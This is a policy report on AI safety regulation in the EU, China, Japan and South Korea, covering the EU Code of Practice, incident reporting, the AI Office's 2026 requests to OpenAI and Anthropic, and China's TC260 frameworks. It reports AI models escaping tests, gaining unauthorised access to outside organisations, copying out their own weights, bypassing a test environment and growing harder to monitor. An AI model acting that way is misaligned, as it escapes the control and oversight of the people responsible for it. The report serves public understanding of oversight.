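The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the nine-month drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety and security chapter sets out a procedure that signatories must follow for each model with systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs named OpenAI's o3 as one of the models they had in mind, so the procedure predates the agents of 2026.

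Every signatory must examine four specified risks. The first is that a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier. The second is loss of control, for which the listed causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The third is large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

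The list of risks that a provider must always assess changed during drafting. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, found that the drafters "seesawed" on it and that early versions had included infringements of fundamental rights. The final list has four risks and leaves these infringements out, though a provider must still look for them itself, along with other threats to public health, safety and society. Civil liberties groups had reason to be unhappy with this, but the list was a gain for addressing extinction risk, since a provider cannot leave loss of control out of its assessment just because it finds the idea far-fetched.

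For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how harm could happen. It then reviews outside research, tests the model, traces the steps by which it could lead to harm, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and monitors the model after release. The provider must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless it shows that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or it searched for evaluators and found none.

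The provider divides each risk into measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do. It must define at least one tier that none of its models has reached, and say which safeguards each tier would require. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests might have missed.

Suppose a provider sets a risk tier that a model reaches if it can break into a defended company network, unaided, in 25% of attempts. Its new model succeeds in two of 20 trials, or 10%. With so few trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, so the true rate could be above 25%. The provider would need more trials, or safeguards that would be adequate if the true rate were 32%. It would also have to consider whether determined attackers could get better results from the model than its testers did.

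If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must strengthen its safeguards and assess the model again. According to CSET, this cycle repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. In the meantime, the provider may have to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. The rule also covers continued development. The sixteen companies at Seoul had promised much the same, but a company that signs the Code makes the promise to a regulator that can fine it for breaking the law.

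As at Seoul, companies set their own limits, so two companies could follow the procedure and still reach opposite decisions about the same model. But each must justify its choices to the AI Office, whose officials can compare the tiers that different companies set.

**Security.** Signatories also have to protect unreleased model weights from outside criminals and from insiders. The insiders include staff and the model itself, which might copy out its own weights or sabotage the company's work.

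By the time a provider releases a model, it must give the AI Office a model report explaining why the provider judged the risks acceptable. The report describes the model's behaviour, the evaluations, the safety margins, the safeguards and any external assessments. It must also list conditions that would invalidate the provider's reasoning, such as a new technique for getting around a safeguard. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version first. Providers must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

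The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it before the model's release. The system therefore works more like filing a tax return, which the authorities may audit later, than like licensing a medicine, for which the manufacturer must wait for permission. The public sees at most a summary of the report.

**Incidents.** A provider must send a first report within a period that depends on what has happened:

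| What happened, or what the provider reasonably suspects | Deadline after the provider learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

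The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider that does not yet understand what happened must still report what it knows and record what is missing.

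Providers have five more days to report a death than a cyberattack, perhaps because a breach may still be spreading, while the cause of a death can take time to establish. The rules leave a bigger gap for near misses. If a model tries to escape and a safeguard stops it, a reporting deadline may not apply. According to act legal, providers include data on near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident. The attempt might appear months later in a model report.

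### The campaign for delay and the AI Omnibus

In 2025 a much broader group of companies tried to postpone the rules. On 3 July, a month before the duties for model providers took effect, more than 40 European chief executives asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. Their companies included Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, as well as Mistral. The executives complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and wanted to delay those for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

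The companies behind the letter had a reasonable complaint about timing. The Act called for the Code by 2 May 2025, and it still had not appeared. European standards bodies were also behind with the technical standards for high-risk systems. But the extra duties for frontier models applied to very few of these companies, most of which buy AI or build on it. Delaying the duties of model providers would have left those buyers with less information about what they were buying.

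A Commission spokesperson replied the next day: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." The Code came out on 10 July and the duties began on schedule. Mistral signed the Code soon after asking for the delay.

That November the Commission proposed amendments, now known as the AI Omnibus, that gave the companies about half of what they wanted. The Commission explained on its AI Act service desk that consultations during 2025 had "revealed implementation challenges". Lawmakers had adopted the amendments by late July 2026. The table shows the main changes, with dates from the Commission and from 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

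| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that creates sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
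| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to inspect and fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The ban was new, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists it as the ninth prohibited practice. The companies won a delay of 12 to 16 months for the part of the law that had begun as product safety. The part that deals with loss of control, which governments had nearly dropped in 2023, did not change; the Commission's online edition marks amended passages and shows none in the articles on systemic risk. One likely reason for the difference is that model providers already had a finished Code and had been under the duties for months, whereas companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards.

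### The powers since August 2026

The Commission can escalate in steps, usually starting with a request to the provider for documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

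Under *Article 93*, the Commission may require a provider to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can try to avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for ignoring such an order, breaking the rules or refusing access to a model. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information can also lead to a fine on its own. An incorrect or misleading answer can too. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, so a case will probably take many months.

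When the European Commission began enforcing the rules, it listed loss of control among the risks of large-scale harm in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It said the rules address "AI acting outside human control", a risk that had "recently drawn public attention". It also announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford and a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

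A few dozen officials at the AI Office are responsible for checking companies that employ thousands. The evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official gave slightly different figures to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, saying that the whole office had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The figure of 36 may be an earlier count of one of those two teams. The office does at least act directly for the whole EU on these models, so its work doesn't depend on national authorities, which several member states have been slow to set up.

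Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The two approaches are compatible at first, since officials learn more from a company that cooperates, but they diverge once a company's answers are inadequate.

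### The first requests and the two cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the office very cooperative until then. He took the requests as a sign that officials now expected companies to have their documents ready.

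Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv, which reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some.

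By October the Commission had sent information requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. Officials sent the requests after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

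In November the Commission questioned both companies again, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), officials also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This question concerns more than the two breaches, because the Code relies on tests and monitoring to detect when a risk has grown, and a model that is hard to monitor undermines both.

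On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against either company and had fined neither.

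### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The two cases may depend on an exclusion that lawmakers wrote to protect research. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. Both breaches happened during tests, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers quickly questioned whether the Commission had a case.

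The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) found it unclear how that limit would apply to a model that escapes a contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither company intended its model to attack anyone. On a strict reading, the exclusion could therefore cover an accident but not a planned trial, which lawmakers can hardly have wanted.

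Some of the law's text supports the Commission. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and the duty to notify can arise during training. Both provisions would lose much of their purpose if the law did not apply to a model until its release. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials might treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The complaint would then be about what the company neglected to consider rather than the experiment itself.

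OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exclusion for work that precedes a model's release if the model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, and Stan described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. The companies' argument is stronger for a model that had never been on sale.

A defeat would leave a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because the law would not cover a model that escapes before release. Lawmakers could amend the exclusion, and MLex reports that some have begun to ask whether they should.

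### The charge of self-declaration

In November 2026 three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about, for instance, compute and evaluation results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

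The procedure relies on the provider's own judgment at almost every stage. A provider calculates its own training compute, so it makes the first decision about whether to notify anyone. It sets its own risk tiers, chooses most of the tests, picks the outside evaluators and judges whether it can do without them. It also decides when it has become "aware" of an incident. A company could make an honest mistake at any of these points, or it could deliberately report a compute figure just below the threshold, and officials in Brussels cannot see its data centres.

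Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post", according to 高. But according to a report linked by Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post or reached only a few officials, and either way the information came from the company.

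The Commission doesn't have to rely on companies' declarations alone. It can punish false statements, inspect models and hire experts, and it has new sources of information in whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. It found the voluntary disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate and asked for more. Some reliance on declarations is unavoidable because companies know far more about their models than any regulator does, and tax authorities also start from what people declare.

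A tax authority can check a declaration against bank records and employers' returns. In the two cases it has pursued in public, the Commission has so far responded to doubts about the companies' information by asking the same companies for more. An independent evaluation would give it evidence from another source, but it has not announced one in either case. Whistleblowers may help, though they tend to come forward after something has gone wrong.

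The letter is right about enforcement as it stood in early December 2026, but the Act already gives the Commission much of the power to verify claims that the letter's signatories want it to use. The Commission mainly lacks staff. It has proposed 38 additional staff for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Eight think tanks want the enforcement team to grow from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), published by the Czech site AI Founders. The site expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints until the team grows.

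## China's safety frameworks and rules, from 2023 to July 2026

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment, which mostly concerns the content of a chatbot's answers, before offering the chatbot to the public. Chinese officials and scientists have also described, in unusually direct terms, an AI system that copies itself and competes with people for control, but in documents with no legal force.

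### The test before release

The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, issued them with six other government bodies. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a translation of the measures, lists their aims as national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the technology.

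Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". A chatbot open to anyone meets that description. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), companies may be exempt if they use generative AI for business-facing products, security tools or scientific research.

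The developer tests its model and sends the results to its provincial cyberspace office. Officials there put their own questions to the model before the application goes to Beijing. The CAC reported that 346 services had completed the process by the end of March 2025.

TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published detailed requirements for the test in February 2024. The requirements listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer had to write at least 2,000 test questions and check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of those answers had to be acceptable. The developer also had to list at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to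 refuse at least 95% of those it was tested on.

None of this measures loss of control. TC260 told providers to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for these abilities. A model could answer every question acceptably and still be able to copy itself to another computer. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* also finds that the measures particularly address the safety of information content.

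The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (SAMR and SAC, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers mostly the same topics. Its English translators doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. A similar gap may weaken the EU's cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

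### What changed between the two frameworks

In September 2024 TC260 published the much broader *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which covers risks ranging from biased training data to chemical weapons. Its passage on loss of control is a single sentence at the end of the list of risks, under "ethical risks". The first remedies it proposes for ethical risks are filtering training data and checking outputs. TC260 also wanted emergency controls on AI in government and critical infrastructure.

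Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Its drafters included universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the revised passage on loss of control at length.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
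| Self-replication | AI might copy itself and acquire outside resources on its own | The same |
| External power | AI might seek it and try to "seize control from humans" | AI might seek it and compete with humanity for control |
| Speed of change | "Fast development" | A sudden "leap" in intelligence, beyond expectation |
| Type of risk | Ethical risk from applications | Wider risk to society that follows from the use of AI |
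| Governance principle | None on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Main remedies | Data filtering, output checks, emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, "one-click control" |

Most of the scenario already appeared in the 2024 version. The cautious phrase "it cannot be excluded", which Jiang quotes from version 2.0, may not be new either. TC260's 2024 English text says "there is a risk", but *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, renders the same passage as a risk that could not be ruled out.

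The leap in intelligence is a more important addition. If capabilities grow steadily, a standards committee can write a rule for a dangerous ability after it appears in a weak form. A sudden jump would leave no time for that, so developers would need safeguards in place beforehand.

Both versions also include self-awareness, which the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on. Developers can test whether a model copies itself, but no accepted test exists for self-awareness.

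In a new appendix, version 2.0 calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. It suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for "extreme situations". These work only on machines that the operator controls, so they would not stop a copy running elsewhere, and the scenario described in version 2.0 includes self-replication.

The same difficulty arises with open-weight models once people have downloaded them. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They find its remedy unsatisfying because the drafters do little more than advise developers to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to another.

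The references to human survival come from commentaries on version 2.0. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained that the new principle is meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. Reuters found an expert interpretation on the CAC's website that used nearly the same wording and also described a scenario of AI "breaking loose".

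These explanations come from experts, not the regulator. But the CAC would be unlikely to publish a reading it rejected, and Chinese officials often use such commentaries to explain a new policy. Sheehan and Singer treat them as a useful but imperfect guide to how officials will apply the document.

TC260 had released a version 3.0 by 23 September 2026, when the newsletter Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* discussed it.

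### How a framework gains force

No regulator can fine a company for ignoring the framework. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee. The framework affects companies only when other bodies turn parts of it into standards or rules.

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. By October, standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect.

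Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. A shop's customer-service bot would presumably rank low, while a highly capable system managing a national power grid would rank near the top. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard, which each sector's regulators could then adapt.

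Rules on labelling AI-generated content became binding first, while work on loss of control has moved more slowly. TC260 issued guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents in September 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. In April 2026 TC260 named agent safety and AI safety guardrails among its six priorities for the year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May 2026 more than 350 representatives of companies and other organisations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

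### The guidelines on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of "AI plus", the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. The campaign aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, so the ministries wanted to increase the use of agents as well as make them safe.

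Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the full text. The ministries want developers to distinguish between decisions only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with permission, and decisions it may make alone. For instance, a travel-booking agent could compare flights on its own, ask before paying, and leave signing a contract to the traveller. The user has a right to know about the decisions the agent makes alone and keeps the final say over them.

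Developers are also supposed to build in limits on the agent's behaviour and improve tools for detecting and blocking improper actions and helping the system recover. For important applications, the ministries want to explore keeping records so that investigators can trace what an agent did. They list "loss of operational control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and privacy leaks. The term here seems to mean a malfunction that an engineer could repair, which is much narrower than the struggle for power described in TC260's frameworks.

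In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where companies may use AI agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For office work and entertainment, they will rely mainly on companies' own assessments and on platform rules. The guidelines place few duties on ordinary users.

Reuters described several of these points as requirements, but much of the text is worded less strongly. It often uses verbs such as "explore", "study" and "encourage" for what companies and officials should do, and it includes no fines or effective date. A bank or hospital that wants to use an agent may face binding conditions once its own regulator writes them.

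Geopolitechs notes that catastrophic risk is not central to the document. Many Chinese experts think American accounts of runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They believe people can still cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access or switch it off.

These precautions are sensible, but they work only if the agent cannot get around them. The Hugging Face breach happened two months after the ministries published the guidelines, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Reuters. Neither incident involved an agent with unlimited resources, so the experts' objection now looks weaker than it did when the guidelines came out.

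Chinese standards work addresses this problem to some extent. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that mainly covers near-term faults, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The report recommends eight new standards, six of them within one to two years.

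### Xi's speech and the missing AI law

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He also said that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

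China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, had already asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* that the explicit reference to loss of control was new. Xi had raised this danger in January about future technologies in general, but Arcesati knew of no earlier case in which he had applied it specifically to AI.

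Arcesati also warned against reading too much into the word "control". In Chinese policy, calling technology "controllable" can mean that it is secure from hackers, serves the state's political needs or comes from a domestic supplier. A foreign government could therefore agree with China that AI must stay under control but mean something quite different by it.

Xi's first recommendation was to encourage openness, including open source, and his second was about safety. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that the government had safety concerns but was not ready to give up open models, because their popularity abroad could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

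Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a modest change of attitude. While Chinese models lagged far behind American ones, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and focused on applications. Xi paid more attention to it as the models approached the frontier. Lu added that China still "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", and that it was unclear whether action would follow.

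A general AI law could strengthen those requirements, but China did not have one in July 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, had put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the 2025 plan. Lawmakers instead revised the Cybersecurity Law to mention AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes that revision as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers, and as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws.

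In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. That suggests renewed interest, but research is an early stage of lawmaking. Schaefer expected more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish, both of which could arrive sooner through standards than through legislation.

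### What Chinese researchers have contributed

Researchers have produced more detailed plans than the government has. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers. It covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks.

For each danger, a developer sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model may cross. A model that stays below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. If a model falls between the two lines, the developer must add safeguards and restrict who uses it. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. The design resembles the Seoul commitments and the EU's risk tiers, but no regulator enforces it.

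The laboratory applied the method to recent models in a companion report and found that none had crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models crossed it. A year later, in August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

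Chinese and Western scientists have also been meeting since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its power. Six months later, TC260 included self-replication and the pursuit of power in its first framework. These ideas were already common in AI safety research, so the overlap doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the committee.

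At a further meeting in July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists issued the "Shanghai Consensus", which called for red lines and for research on AI that is safe by design. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Geoffrey Hinton also met Chinese officials privately during his visit. At the World AI Conference that month, Zheng Nanning warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on AI in April.

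Scientists also take part in writing standards. On 31 March 2026 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, told the first meeting of TC260's working group on AI safety that the group should anticipate frontier risks. Scientists' involvement means a research proposal could become an official test, though none had become a test for loss of control by July.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety in November 2025. The report described loss of control as a real risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT's view matters because it helps write standards and runs its own safety evaluations. Those evaluations are voluntary for Chinese companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

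China's counterpart to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). It is a network of existing organisations, unlike Britain's institute, which is a government laboratory with its own testing staff. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but expect it to face substantial challenges at home and growing tension abroad.

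The association may be useful to foreign institutes mainly as a partner to talk to. It would be much more useful if its members could test unreleased Chinese models and share the results. They would need the companies' consent or a new legal power to do so.

### China's offer to other countries

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road forum (Liu and Xu, 2025, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*), two weeks before the Bletchley summit. On safety, the initiative called for AI that is more secure, reliable, controllable and fair, according to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). China has since put more effort into helping developing countries use AI.

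In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, as Geopolitechs reported. The conference where he spoke released a global action plan the same day. The plan opens by describing AI as an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the organisation on 16 July 2026. DW named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also lists new centres for applying AI and a weather warning system for 30 countries.

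None of these promises concerns testing frontier models. They may still appeal to governments that have no frontier developer and cannot make one cooperate, because an early storm warning is useful to them right away. Schaefer sees the organisation as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and wants to see broader membership before judging it a success.

The organisation could eventually help with extinction risk if its members agreed on how to report dangerous incidents or test agents. It would also include governments that took no part in the testing statement at Bletchley. According to Geopolitechs, it will probably replace the safety association as China's main channel for international work on AI safety. That would move this work from a specialist safety body to one with a much wider purpose.

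### What regulators have enforced

Chinese warnings about loss of control may indicate future rules, or they may be meant mainly for foreign audiences. Sheehan and Singer considered both possibilities for the 2025 framework and concluded that it was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards. However, TC260 also published official English translations of both versions and tied the first to Xi's global initiative, which suggests a diplomatic purpose.

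A more sceptical view is that Chinese officials mean something different by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of its approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. TC260's first framework supports this view, because it counts threats to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions that disrupt the supply of chips as AI risks. Officials who promise to make AI safe may have any of these risks in mind.

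Most publicly known enforcement has concerned content and consumer protection. In June 2025 the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Its targets included services that had skipped the required filing, tools for making fake nude images, and unlabelled AI content. There is no public record that, before August 2026, a Chinese regulator blocked or withdrew a model because people might lose control of it.

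The lack of announced delays is not conclusive, because the filing process is confidential and officials could have delayed a model without saying so. It may also be that no Chinese model gave them cause for a delay before 2026. But the published standards for the process contain no test for self-replication or evasion of oversight, so a model is unlikely to be delayed on those grounds.

The evidence fits the domestic reading better than the diplomatic one, though the warnings have reached the people who write standards but not yet those who enforce them. A purely diplomatic exercise would not need a working group on agent safety or a national standard for grading risks. Yet TC260 described self-replicating AI in September 2024, and almost two years later no developer had to test for it. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric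 and practice. In September 2026, Beijing rejected a slowdown, which is consistent with that assessment.

If the government changed its mind, it would not have to wait for a general AI law. The CAC, unlike the EU's AI Office, already decides whether a public chatbot may launch, and TC260 could add a self-replication test to the assessment used for that decision.

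## Japan's and South Korea's AI laws, from 2023 to 2026

Japan and South Korea each have a general AI law, which China still lacked in July 2026. Japan's law has no penalties. South Korea's law imposes safety duties on developers of very large models, but the government has promised not to punish anyone until at least January 2027. Officials in both countries worry at least as much about falling behind in AI as about its dangers.

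### The Hiroshima code of conduct

In 2023, Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. At the Hiroshima summit that May, days before the one-sentence extinction statement came out, the G7 leaders started a joint process on generative AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they published a code of conduct for AI developers.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 voluntary actions, of which the first matters most for extinction risk. Developers should test their systems in secure environments at several points, particularly before release, and use outside testers as well as their own. They should pay attention, "as appropriate", to these dangers:

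- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harm to health and safety, including through control of physical systems
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- threats to democratic values and human rights
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

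EU lawmakers later used nearly the same words about self-replication and chain reactions in Recital 110 of the AI Act.

Under the code, developers should also publish the results of adversarial testing, watch for misuse after release, protect model weights from insiders and tell governments about dangerous capabilities. They should also share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The code builds on the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which use "AI actors" to mean the people and organisations that build and run AI systems, not the systems themselves.

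The G7 governments wrote that nobody should develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but they gave no method for deciding when a risk is substantial. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stricter on this point, because each company was supposed to set a threshold in advance.

In February 2025 the OECD launched a scheme that lets companies report how they follow the code by answering a standard set of questions, and it publishes their answers. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a participating company must report again at least once a year and attest that its information is true to the best of its knowledge.

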